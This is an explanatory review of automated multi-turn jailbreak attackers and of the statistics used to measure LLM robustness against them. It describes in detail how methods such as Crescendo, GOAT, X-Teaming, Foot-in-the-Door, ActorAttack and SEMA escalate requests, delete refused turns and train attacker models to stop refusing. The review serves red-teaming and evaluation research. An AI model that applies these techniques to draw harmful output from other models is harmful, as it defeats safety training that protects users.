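# Automated Multi-Turn Attacker Agents as Instruments for Measuring Robustness

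## What an automated attacker measures

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Training on large amounts of text gives it some abilities that its developers do not want to offer everyone, such as help with malware or fraud. They add safety training, a later stage that teaches the model to turn down harmful requests and still answer ordinary ones. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes the standard sequence, in which developers fine-tune the model on example answers, train a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then tune the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In Constitutional AI, a related method, a model writes many of the critiques and preferences itself, guided by principles that people wrote. The visible result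 of safety training is the refusal, in which the model treats a request as harmful and declines it.

A jailbreak is an input written to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. *AMT-X* (2026), a paper on one automated attack system, repeats Alexander Wei and colleagues' explanation of why jailbreaks work. Safety training pushes the model to be both helpful and harmless, and the framing of a request can lead it to put helpfulness first. Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can understand, so the model may answer a request in an unfamiliar form instead of refusing it. Long adversarial conversations are likely to contain such forms.

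Developers try to find these failures before outsiders do, a practice known as red teaming. At first, people did most of this work. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argued that manual testing cannot cover the range of situations a model might encounter, which is the main reason to give the job to another language model.

### Why a conversation differs from a single prompt

A single-prompt attack has to put its whole purpose into one message. In a conversation the attacker can spread that purpose out. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the target's reply at turn *t* as

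r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}),

where M is the target, q_t is the attacker's latest message and H_{t−1} is everything both sides have written before it. A message that looks harmless alone can draw a harmful answer once earlier turns have set up a frame and the target has gone along with it. Tests that treat each query independently cannot show this dependence on history, as *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) points out.

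Single-turn and multi-turn tests can give very different results. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) took 466 questions that a patient might ask a medical chatbot and that invite an unsafe answer, then had GPT-4o-mini press for such an answer over three more turns. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe replies to 34.8% and 31.8% of the opening questions, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.43). At the fourth turn, the rates were 78.8% and 4.1%. Earlier turns can evidently make a model's replies either less safe or safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth.

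Extra turns do not always matter so much. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacker model trained against another AI agent reached a peak success rate of 73.1% on the hardest tasks with a single message, and 77.4% with up to three turns. It seems safest to treat single-turn and multi-turn robustness as separate quantities, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn testing.

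### Target, attacker model and judge

The target is the model or system under test. The attacker model writes the messages sent to it, and a judge (a model, a simpler classifier or a person) decides whether a reply counts as a success. A program gives the attacker model a harmful goal and the conversation so far, passes the new message to the target, collects the reply and often sends it to the judge immediately. The program then continues the conversation, retries the turn, starts over or stops. The attacker model, judge and program together make up the attacker agent. In the usual "black-box" setting, the agent receives only the target's text and has no access to its internal workings or system prompt.

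The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common form, which amounts to

ASR = (1/n) × Σ Sᵢ,

where n is the number of goals and Sᵢ is 1 if the judge accepts at least one of up to K replies for goal *i*, and 0 otherwise.

The goals usually come from a published list, and HarmBench is a standard source. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 tied to an image, in seven categories that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. HarmBench summarises the usage policies of four AI companies and sets out behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. Zhang and colleagues use a subset of 159 behaviours adopted in earlier work on multi-turn attacks, so each goal changes their ASR by about 0.6 percentage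 points.

Mazeika and colleagues created HarmBench partly because earlier results were not comparable. They counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, and found that changing only the maximum length of the target's reply could shift the ASR by up to 30%.

The denominator used to calculate the success rate also varies. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic models on 7,826 goals and divided successes by attempts. The attacks refine or disguise a prompt and do not hold a conversation, but the arithmetic is the same. One family of attacks tried six fixed disguises on every goal against Claude Opus 4.8, with 80 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. If those 80 successes were all on different goals, the rate per goal would be 1.0%, six times as high, with no change in the target's behaviour.

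### What the percentage is an estimate of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, approach such problems through statistics and the theory of measurement in social science. They start from a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The doctors want to compare the survival rates each treatment would give in the wider patient population. Statisticians call such a population rate the estimand, and the observed rates are estimates of it. If the researchers had followed the new group for two years and the standard group for three, the two percentages would measure survival over different periods, and adding patients would not make the comparison sound.

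An ASR stands in the same relation to the probability that an attack succeeds. To say which probability, Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a probabilistic threat model with these components:

- Success criteria: an ideal rule for whether a given reply to a given goal is the undesirable behaviour, such as an expert's ruling on whether it breaks a stated policy.
- A goal distribution: which harmful requests matter, and in what proportions.
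- Conditions: the constraints, resources and information under which the attack runs.

Another choice is the aggregation rule, which determines how the results of separate attempts combine into one verdict per goal. The judge is only a proxy for the success criteria, as the list of goals is for the goal distribution.

Two ASRs are then comparable if it makes sense to compare their estimands (conceptual coherence) and each ASR accurately estimates its own estimand (measurement validity). The medical researchers' comparison in the example lacked conceptual coherence. Chouldechova and colleagues find the same fault in published jailbreak work, including a comparison in which one attack had hundreds of attempts per goal and the other had one.

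The medical chatbot results depend on how unsafe replies are counted. Sheoran and Hao counted unsafe replies *at* turn four, but a tester could instead count the conversations that had contained one *by* turn four. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that cumulative rate would be at least 31.8%, since that many conversations had an unsafe reply at the start. For GPT-4.1-mini, it would be between 78.8% and 100%. The gap between the two models would therefore shrink from nineteenfold to about threefold at most. Both measures are legitimate. The turn-four rate shows how the target behaves after sustained pressure, while the cumulative rate shows how often a user would have received an unsafe reply along the way. Comparing one study's turn-four rate with another's cumulative rate would be misleading.

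Ulurmak and Kurban list what a study must state for its ASR to be interpretable: the taxonomy of harmful behaviour, the attacker's access, the attempt budget and stopping rule, the judge and its treatment of partial answers, how much the defence impairs harmless use, and the exact version and settings of the target. They argue that if any of these is left out, ASRs that look comparable can be estimates of different quantities. The effect on harmless use seems slightly out of place in this list, because it does not change what an ASR estimates. It still matters for interpretation, since a target that refused every request would have a perfect score.

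A measurement can be invalid because of the goals the attacker is given. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, which had reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities. They compared the ten prompts in that category with the OpenAI policy likely in force at the time, and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Many of the prompts asked only whether the model *could* do something. A high ASR on such goals is weak evidence of danger. They also doubt claims that a model is more vulnerable to one category of harm than another, because nobody has calibrated the goals for difficulty and one category may contain easier goals.

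The judge is the other weak point. If it makes different errors on different targets, two equally safe targets will get different scores. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that puts requests into little-used languages, using 50 goals and three small models. The measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a language model following a detailed rubric. They note that disagreement between judges does not establish which is wrong, because the judges may use different definitions of success. Here the transcripts help settle the question. Of the 50 final responses they inspected from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, which is not a successful attack under any sensible definition.

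Running the same procedure on every target does not guarantee validity either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that leaks into the training data of a system's next version. The test is unchanged, but its scores no longer mean the same thing. Conversely, a study of toxic speech in Canada would need different tests in English and French to measure the same concept.

### When the test items depend on the target

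With a fixed question set, every target receives the same questions. Some multi-turn studies keep this property. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tests a defence by replaying scripted conversations unchanged, and leaves adaptive adversaries as an open limitation. With a live attacker, the researcher fixes the goal and the attacker's instructions, but another model writes the test items during the test, based on the target's earlier replies. Two targets that answer the opening message differently therefore face different tests from the second message onwards. The length of the test can also vary with the target. The attacker model in *SEMA-Auto* (2026) reads the replies and decides when to stop.

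This drawback is often worth accepting, because real adversaries adapt too. On GPT-4.1-mini, Sheoran and Hao measured 58.6% unsafe replies at turn four with a frozen script and 78.8% with the live attacker. A developer who relied on the script would have put this attacker's rate 20 points too low. But the higher figure describes GPT-4o-mini attacking GPT-4.1-mini under certain instructions, and a different attacker model might have produced a different figure. The attacker is one of the conditions of the threat model, so a full statement of the estimand has to name it, for instance as the chance that a given attacker agent succeeds against the target within ten turns.

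Franco measured a pooled ASR of 2.72% for Claude Fable 5 over two families of attack, and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1, some months later. Between the two tests, a newer attacker model had replaced the old one. Franco therefore treats the result as a comparison of target-and-attacker pairs, and defends the direction of the difference but not its size. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would separate the attacker's effect from the target's, but this had not been done. *ADVERSA* (2026) argues more generally that pipelines using one off-the-shelf attacker without studying how it fails produce measurements with "unconstrained error bars on the attacker side".

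### Proving a weakness, ranking targets, ranking attacks

If an attacker is used to prove that a weakness exists, one genuine success is enough, and the attacker's budget and choice of goals hardly affect the conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and exempt it from their argument. Franco's campaigns produced 620 harmful completions from Fable 5, each confirmed by at least four of five judge models, and the later change of attacker does not weaken that finding. An existence proof cannot establish how often the target fails, and a search that finds nothing does not prove that the target is robust.

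To rank targets, an evaluation should use the same goals, attacker agent and budget for each, and its judge should err equally often on each. Even then, the comparison depends on which attempts are counted. Under an attack that searches a branching tree of prompts, Franco recorded an ASR of 8.52% for Opus 4.8 and 5.02% for Fable 5, but Fable 5 often returned nothing. Among attempts that drew a reply, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.13% for Opus 4.8 and 9.74% for Fable 5. A company choosing a model to deploy may reasonably count an empty response as safe and prefer the rates over all attempts, while a researcher asking which model resists better when it replies would want the rates over answered attempts.

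Ranking attacks also requires comparable numbers, which means holding the target constant and giving every attack comparable opportunities. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with DeepInception, which wraps it in nested fiction. On the model Vicuna-7B, rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When they allowed each method at most five candidate replies per goal, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The number of replies alone may not explain the reversal, because the change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, and they did not repeat the complete experiment to see how much the rates vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues found that controlling turns, retries, sampled strategies and judges substantially changed the ranking of five published multi-turn attacks. An attack may therefore appear better partly because its designers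 allowed it more search.

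## How the main attackers are built

Published attackers usually come as complete programs, each with its own way of planning a conversation, writing messages, judging replies and giving up. When one of them beats another, any of these parts could be the reason. Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to pull the parts apart. It represents every multi-turn attack as five modules, so that a researcher can replace one and leave the others alone:

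- Strategy (π) is the high-level plan, such as a persona, a series of topics, or a gradual path from background information to a specific request. Some attackers follow one strategy for every goal, and others have a model write new ones.
- Prompt generation (G) turns the strategy into messages. Offline generation writes the whole series before the conversation starts, while online generation writes each message after the target's previous reply.
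- Evaluation (E) turns a reply into a signal, such as a refusal flag, a yes-or-no verdict, a measure of similarity to the goal, or a harmfulness score from 1 to 5.
- Refinement (U) rewrites a message that failed and keeps its place in the plan.
- Flow control (C) picks the next action, which may be to advance, retry, return to an earlier turn or stop.

### One turn, step by step

For a harmful goal x and a target M, Zhang and colleagues write turn *t* as four operations:

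q_t ~ G(π, x, H_{t−1}, e_{<t}; γ)

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

e_t = E(r_t, x)

a_t = C(H_t, e_t)

The generator writes a message q_t from the strategy, the goal, the conversation so far and any earlier evaluation signals. γ indicates whether generation is offline or online, and ~ means the message is sampled, so the same inputs can produce different wording on another run. The target replies, the evaluator scores the reply, and the flow controller chooses an action a_t. If the action is a retry, the refinement module replaces q_t with U(q_t, e_t) and the target answers again.

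Suppose an attacker has completed two turns. The generator writes a third message, the target refuses, and the evaluator scores the refusal 1 out of 5. The flow controller triggers a retry. The program deletes the refused exchange from the history, the refinement module writes a milder message, and the target answers with some general information. This reply scores 3, so the attack advances to turn four. The conversation is three turns long and contains no refusal, although the target has produced four replies. MT-JailBench therefore limits turns and "interactions" separately, where an interaction is any exchange with the target, including a retry. If the attacker did not delete failed exchanges, the target would still have the refusal in its context at turn four.

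The published attackers differ most visibly in when they write their messages. Some write each message after reading the target's last reply, some start from a script and revise it, and at least one never reads the replies. Their original success rates appear below only as history, because the targets were mostly models from 2023 to 2025 and the goals, judges and budgets differed from paper to paper.

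### Attackers that write each message as they go

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, which uses the same strategy for every goal. The attacker opens with a harmless question related to the goal, then asks for slightly more each time, referring back to what the target has just written. The researchers first did this by hand. When the target refused, they edited the message and sent it again if the chat service allowed it, and otherwise started a new chat.

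Crescendomation automates the Crescendo attack. The attacker model, GPT-4, writes each question using a description of the method, examples of successful conversations, the target's latest reply, and a record of earlier questions, summarised replies and scores. A "Refusal Judge" then checks whether the target declined or a content filter was triggered. If so, the program backtracks by deleting the question from the history that the target sees. It keeps the question in the attacker model's record, marked as refused, so that the attacker model can take account of what failed.

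If the target did not refuse, another judge returns a verdict, a percentage and an explanation. A secondary judge then reviews the explanation. Russinovich and colleagues added the secondary judge because the one it checks, also GPT-4, sometimes found that a reply had completed the task but still did not label it a success because the content was unsafe.

They also tested whether building on the target's own words helps the attacker. They took a three-message conversation that led LLaMA-2 70b to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured how likely its answer was to begin with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot". The last message had a 99.9% chance of success after both earlier messages, and 17.3% without the first. When the last message named the word instead of referring back to the target's text, the chance fell below 1%. This is one mild example on one model, and the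 first word of an answer is only a proxy for compliance. Still, the size of the drop suggests that the back-reference contributes a good deal to the attack's success.

Crescendomation made ten separate runs at each goal, with up to ten rounds per run. On 50 goals from AdvBench, an early list of harmful requests, an average of 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 succeeded, and 98.0% of goals had at least one success in ten runs. The paper's prose describes a loop that continues until the attack succeeds, but its printed algorithm has no exit on success, so someone rebuilding the attacker would have to choose between the two. The algorithm also counts a backtracked question as one of the ten rounds, so frequent refusals shorten the conversation.

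Crescendo follows a strategy set by its designers, whereas in GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) the attacker model chooses an approach at every turn. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta gave the model short descriptions and examples of seven known techniques (*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, 2024). Some control the wording of the target's reply, some place a harmful request beside harmless ones, and some use fiction or role-play. At each turn the attacker model writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal, a strategy that draws on one or more techniques, and a message, which is the only part the program sends to the target. Because the techniques are plain text in the attacker model's instructions, a tester can add another without training the model.

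In MT-JailBench's terms, GOAT consists almost entirely of online generation. It has no in-loop judge, separate refinement step or backtracking, so any refusals stay in the conversation. It runs to the turn limit unless the target runs out of room for more text. A judge then reads every reply and counts the attack as a success if any reply is unsafe. Pavlova and colleagues say that GOAT needs about a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo. They set the limit at five turns for all targets because the one with the least room, Llama 2 7B, could hold only 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of conversation.

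The attacker was a "helpful-only" model, trained to assist regardless of safety. With ten conversations per goal, it succeeded at least once on 97% of 100 goals against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4-Turbo. Because the conversation length is fixed, the estimand is fairly easy to state. It is the chance that at least one of ten five-turn conversations with this attacker contains an unsafe reply.

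X-Teaming also writes its messages online, but it separates that job from planning. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, divided the attacker agent into four roles:

- The planner (GPT-4o) writes several plans for each goal. A plan has a persona, a context, an overall approach and an outline of what each turn should achieve. The planner works in batches and sees its earlier plans, which encourages it to write different ones.
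- The attacker (Qwen-2.5-32B) writes each message from the plan, the conversation and the scores so far.
- The verifier (GPT-4o) scores every reply from 1, a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 5, full compliance.
- The prompt optimiser rewrites messages that did badly. It uses TextGrad, a method that imitates numerical optimisation in words. A model writes a criticism of the message in light of the verifier's score, and then revises the message to answer the criticism.

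If a reply scores at least as high as the previous one, the attacker moves to the next step of the plan. If the score falls, the optimiser tries up to four times to improve the message. If the plan runs out before the turn limit without a score of 5, the planner extends it with the same persona and context. A score of 5 ends the attack as a success, and reaching the turn limit ends the current plan.

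Under this rule, X-Teaming's attacker responds only when the score falls. Two refusals in a row both score 1, so the attacker goes on to the next step without repairing anything. Crescendo, by contrast, responds to any refusal.

Rahman and colleagues reported success on 94.3% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3, using ten plans per goal and seven turns. Their often-quoted 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from a larger configuration of fifty plans, ten turns and five optimisation tries. Both sets of results appear in the same table, and a note underneath explains the difference.

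### Attackers that start from a script

Chain of Attack (Yang, Tang et al., 2024) starts by planning offline. A model writes several candidate series of up to five messages that move progressively closer to the goal, and the program selects one series. It sends the messages in order and decides after each reply whether to continue with the planned series.

That decision rests on semantic similarity, a number for how close two texts are in meaning. The program computes three such numbers, each comparing a reply with the goal:

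- S(t), for the current reply.
- S(t−1), for the reply at the previous turn.
- S′(t), for the reply that the target gives to the current message when it arrives alone, with no conversation before it.

If S(t) is higher than both S(t−1) and S′(t), the attack is getting closer to the goal and the conversation is helping, so the program advances. If S(t) is below S(t−1) but S′(t) is above it, the message works better alone than in context, so the program infers that the history is hurting the attack and goes back a turn. In all other cases it rewrites the current message.

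Suppose the previous reply had a similarity of 0.50. If the current reply scores 0.60 in context and the message alone scores 0.40, the program advances. If the scores are 0.45 in context and 0.55 alone, it goes back. If they are 0.45 in context and 0.40 alone, it rewrites the message. The attack ends when a separate judge model classifies it as successful, or after 20 iterations.

The separate judge is necessary because a reply can be close in subject to a harmful goal and still be safe. The similarity test also requires an additional call to the target at every iteration to compute S′(t), and these calls would not count toward a limit on conversation turns.

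Yang and colleagues ran the attack with and without this feedback. On one set of 50 goals, the script alone succeeded 28% of the time against GPT-3.5-turbo and 4% against Llama-2-7b. With feedback, the attack succeeded 68% and 28% of the time. Reading the replies evidently helped, but the version with feedback could also make many more attempts, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

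Foot-in-the-Door is named after a psychological effect. In a classic experiment, people who had agreed to display a small sign in favour of safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, ugly one later. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this effect to language models. An assistant model writes 12 messages that escalate from a harmless question to the full goal, and the program sends them in order.

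When the target refuses, the program deletes the refused message and checks the previous exchange. If the target answered that earlier message properly, the increase in harmfulness was presumably too large, so the assistant model writes a message of intermediate harmfulness. If the earlier answer was evasive, the program asks the target to revise that answer to fit the message better before the escalation continues. Weng and colleagues call this second repair "Re-Align".

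According to the printed algorithm, the attacker then moves to the next level without resending the message that the target refused. A refusal at the highest level would therefore end the conversation on an intermediate message. During the loop, the program checks only for refusals and evasive answers, and success is judged afterwards. Weng and colleagues reported an average success rate of 94% across seven targets on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful goals, with three attempts per goal and an average of 16 queries.

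ActorAttack bases its plans on people and things connected with the goal. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), which also calls the method ActorBreaker, borrows from the sociologist Bruno Latour the idea that anything exists within a network of "actors", which can be people, books, institutions or movements. For each goal, a model fills in a tree with six types of actor: those that create the harmful thing, carry it out, distribute it, receive it, make it easier or regulate it. Each named actor offers a different way to approach the subject. The success rate on GPT-4o depended on the type of actor, ranging from 32% for regulation actors to 52% for distribution actors.

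The attacker model then lists the topics that lead from the actor to the goal. It writes the messages by "self-talk", predicting the target's reply to each message before writing the next. Ren and colleagues reason that language models will often give similar answers because they learn from similar data. The attacker writes the complete script before the target receives anything, so a tester can send the same script to several targets.

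An optional step adapts the script during the conversation. A GPT-4 judge reads each reply, and if the target does not know the answer, the program drops the attempt and starts another. If the target refuses, the attacker model softens the wording. This step probably makes the attacker stronger, but two targets given the same script may then receive different messages. Ren and colleagues reported an average success rate of 77.7% across six targets, using three actors per goal and at most five messages per actor.

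### A trained attacker that never sees the replies

All six attackers above rely on instructions to a general-purpose model. SEMA, by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trains a model for the job. The trained model writes the entire conversation in one output:

(q_1, …, q_T) ~ A(instructions, x)

The target's replies do not appear on the right-hand side, which makes this an "open-loop" attack. (The similarly named SEMA-Auto does read the replies.)

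Feng and colleagues give two reasons for the choice. First, if each message depends on the last reply, the number of possible conversations multiplies at every turn, and searching them is slow and expensive. Second, an attacker that adapts to the replies can drift from its goal. For example, a mild deflection early on may lead to a polite discussion of ethics, in which the target never refuses but the attack still fails.

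Training has two stages. In the first, the developers fine-tune the attacker model on plans that it wrote itself, so that it stops refusing the task and learns to produce a usable list of messages. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several plans for a goal and training makes the better ones more likely. To find out which are better, the developers play each plan against a training target and have a judge model score the final reply r_T:

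R = ½ × Alignment(r_T, x) × [Risk(r_T) + Detail(r_T)]

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Alignment measures whether the reply still answers the original goal, Risk measures how harmful it is, and Detail measures how specific it is. Because Alignment multiplies the rest, a harmful reply on the wrong subject gets a low reward. If Risk and Detail are both 0.9, the reward is 0.81 when Alignment is 0.9, and 0.18 when it is 0.2. The developers add a separate formatting reward of 1 if the program can read the plan and 0 otherwise.

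The training algorithm then compares the plans in each group, which were all written for the same goal. A plan counts as good if its reward is above the group's average. Its distance from that average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards, determines the strength of the adjustment. Because plans are compared only within their group, no one has to decide in advance what a good reward is for an easy or a difficult goal.

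SEMA doesn't see the target's replies during testing, but its training reward depends on the replies of one model. In the main experiments, that model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the starting point for the attacker. A high success rate against a closely related model could therefore partly reflect its similarity to the training target. But the attacks also work on other models. Averaged over three targets, one of them a closed commercial model, SEMA succeeded on 80.1% of AdvBench goals with one attempt each.

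In Feng and colleagues' tests, an open-loop attacker beat the reply-reading attackers they compared it with, even though it cannot recover from a refusal or exploit an unexpected opening. It also lets the tester send every target the same messages, as with a fixed question set. SEMA counts only the final reply, so unlike GOAT, it would not record a success for an unsafe reply at turn two of a conversation that ended in a refusal.

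### The seven designs compared

| Attacker | Who plans | When messages are written | Feedback during the conversation | What ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | The designers, with one strategy for all goals | After each reply | Replies, refusal check, success score | Ten rounds, or success according to the prose description |
| GOAT | The attacker model, anew at each turn | After each reply | Replies only | Five turns |
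| X-Teaming | A separate planner model | After each reply, following a plan | Replies and scores from 1 to 5 | A score of 5, or the turn limit on the last plan |
| Chain of Attack | A model that writes candidate scripts | In advance, with rewriting | Replies, similarity to the goal, yes-or-no verdict | Success or 20 iterations |
| Foot-in-the-Door | An assistant model that writes a 12-step ladder | In advance, with bridging messages after refusals | Refusals and evasive answers | The end of the ladder |
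| ActorAttack | The attacker model, with one plan per actor | In advance, with optional rewriting | None, or a check for refusals and "don't know" answers | The end of the script for the last actor |
| SEMA | The trained attacker model | In advance, all at once | None | The end of the script |

The table follows the original papers, and later versions with the same names sometimes differ. Zhang and colleagues' version of X-Teaming advances only when a score beats the best so far, while the original also advances when the score stays the same. Their version of Foot-in-the-Door detects refusals by looking for stock phrases, while the original uses a language model. Their version of Chain of Attack goes back a turn whenever S(t) is below both of the other numbers, so it goes back more often than the original.

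For the module swaps, they also replaced Chain of Attack's backtracking with retries and left out Re-Align so that modules from different attackers would fit together. These compromises are reasonable, since a common framework would be hard to build without them. But their finding that prompt generation accounts for most of the variation in success applies to the simplified modules, and the changes may have weakened a small module more than a large one.

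Another design separates the part of the attacker that proposes messages from the part that controls what the target can see. Dou and Yang (2026) did this in *AJAR* for Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. One program suggests and scores messages, and a language model called the "Auditor" decides which exchanges stay in the conversation. Dou and Yang separated these roles because an attacker may privately discard a bad message that the target has already read, and the failed attempt can make later refusals more likely.

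On 200 HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 65.0% in its native form to 76.0% under the Auditor. With the Auditor, it succeeded on 47 goals that the native version had missed and failed on 25 that the native version had achieved. In 36 of the 47, the Auditor had deleted at least one exchange before the success. Deletion is therefore a plausible cause of the improvement, but this is unconfirmed because the Auditor also makes other decisions and Dou and Yang did not run it with deletion switched off.

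*AMT-X* objects more generally that even the attackers that plan ahead write a new free-form plan for each goal, so two runs of the same attack can go in different directions and a researcher cannot easily tell which part produced a success. Its own attacker follows a fixed series of phases, each with a stated objective, a turn limit and rules for moving on. After each reply, an analyser grades how firmly the target refused, how cooperative it was and how much it disclosed, and these grades determine the next phase. The attacker model draws on a library of 31 techniques sorted by phase.

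This makes the control logic much easier to inspect, and a researcher can stop the attack at a chosen phase to see what the later phases contribute. It improves reproducibility less than *AMT-X* suggests, because the attacker model still samples its wording. The same conversation always leads to the same phase, but a slightly different message can draw a different reply and change which phases follow.

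## How the attacker model's capability changes the result

Testers can run Crescendo, GOAT or a similar program with either a small open model or a much stronger one as the attacker. They often choose based on cost or on which models don't refuse the task, but the choice can double the attack success rate.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this effect across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used 22 open models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families as attackers. The 29 targets were the same 22 models in their original form and seven closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

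### How the study worked

Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so Panfilov and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. Some of the models then began to answer the harmful question themselves instead of getting the target to answer it. Also training them on 1,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following reduced this problem. The fine-tuning changed the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law, by at most four percentage points.

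The researchers tested each pair on the first 50 goals in HarmBench, using up to four attack methods. PAIR rewrites a single prompt after each reply, TAP searches a tree of prompts, and PAP applies persuasion techniques from a list. Only Crescendo holds a conversation. The attacker had up to 25 tries at each goal (24 for Crescendo, in three conversations of eight rounds). A judge that took no part in the attack scored every reply, and a single successful reply counted as success on that goal. For most of the analysis, the researchers kept only the highest success rate that any method reached for each pair.

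The results therefore describe any-of-25 success by the best available method, and for many pairs that method did not involve a conversation. To save money and computing time, Panfilov and colleagues did not run Crescendo against the closed targets or with the weakest attackers. Where they ran it, PAIR and TAP generally beat it with a similar number of queries, although Crescendo did relatively well against the more robust targets. They suggest, plausibly, that Crescendo's original success owed much to its GPT-4 attacker, but they did not test GPT-4 in that role.

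An attacker's average success rate across targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target declined slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and fell steeply beyond that point. When Panfilov and colleagues repeated PAIR on 50 goals from another list, ClearHarm, every attacker succeeded more often than on HarmBench. Success again rose with the attacker's capability, so the trend does not seem to depend on one choice of goals.

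Weak attackers may do badly partly because of formatting errors. The attack programs expect messages in a fixed format, and the researchers counted an attempt in the wrong format as a failure. A small model can therefore score badly without ever sending the target a real message.

### The capability gap

To compare an attacker with a target, Panfilov and colleagues convert both exam scores with the logit function and subtract:

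logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The capability gap δ is positive when the attacker is more capable than the target. The logit stretches differences near the ends of the scale, so a rise in the attacker's score from 0.20 to 0.30 adds 0.54 to the gap, while a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50. A plain difference in scores fitted the data less well than the logit. The logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted marginally better, but the researchers kept the logit because they expect it to work better as models approach the maximum exam score.

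For each target, they then fitted a straight line across all the attackers:

logit(ASR) = k × δ + b

The slope k measures how quickly success rises with the gap, and b is the log-odds of success when attacker and target have equal scores. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between.

Suppose a tester runs two attackers against one target, and the attackers score 0.45 and 0.62 on the exam, close to the scores of the study's 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attackers. Their logits are −0.20 and 0.49, so the stronger attacker's gap is 0.69 larger. The target's score doesn't affect this difference because it is the same in both tests. Panfilov and colleagues give a median slope of 1.73 across targets, so the log-odds of success rise by 1.73 × 0.69 = 1.19, which multiplies the odds by 3.3. If the weaker attacker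 succeeded on 30% of goals, the stronger one should succeed on about 59%.

The same change of attacker matters less near the ends of the curve, where it would raise the success rate from 5% to 15%, or from 90% to 97%. The slope also varies by target. If the weaker attacker succeeds 30% of the time, the stronger one would succeed 49% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro (fitted slope 1.18) and 64% of the time against Qwen2.5-72B (fitted slope 2.05).

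The example uses only the slope because the median line's intercept seems inconsistent with the paper's individual fits. The median line has an intercept of −0.79, which implies 31% success at equal capability. But outside four outliers, the individual fits have positive intercepts for 19 of 23 targets, which implies success rates above 50%. This discrepancy matters most for predictions of absolute success rates, such as the paper's forecast that human attackers will become less effective.

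Because ASR varies with the attacker's capability, two laboratories could test the same target with the same program but different attacker models, report 30% and 59%, and both be right. A low ASR may mean that the target is robust or that the attacker was weak, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone. *TRACE* (2026) addresses this by naming its main attacker, Qwen3-32B, and stating that it is stronger than the target in every comparison. A low rate in those tests is therefore unlikely to result from an attacker weaker than the target.

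### How much the target's capability matters

The evidence about attackers is much better than the evidence about targets. Each curve was fitted to a single target, so the target's exam score is constant and the curve would fit equally well using only the attacker's score. The gap between the two scores is useful only if the curves for different targets coincide, and they do so only partly. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family matched the results on closed reasoning models well. But when attacker and target are equally capable, the individual fits give an ASR of 18% for Llama-3.2-1B and 95% for Qwen2.5-32B.

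The fits also show how the success rate varies with the target when the attacker is held constant. For an attacker that scores 0.50, they give a success rate of 63% against Llama-3.2-1B and 65% against Llama-3.3-70B, although these targets score 0.17 and 0.60 on the exam. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate falls from 96% against the smallest model to 85% against the largest. So within a family, a more capable target seems to be only slightly harder to attack, or no harder.

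The steep fall beyond 0.62 must come almost entirely from the closed models, since the only open target above that score was Qwen2.5-72B, at 0.63. Closed models differ from open ones in capability, safety training and perhaps additional filters, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

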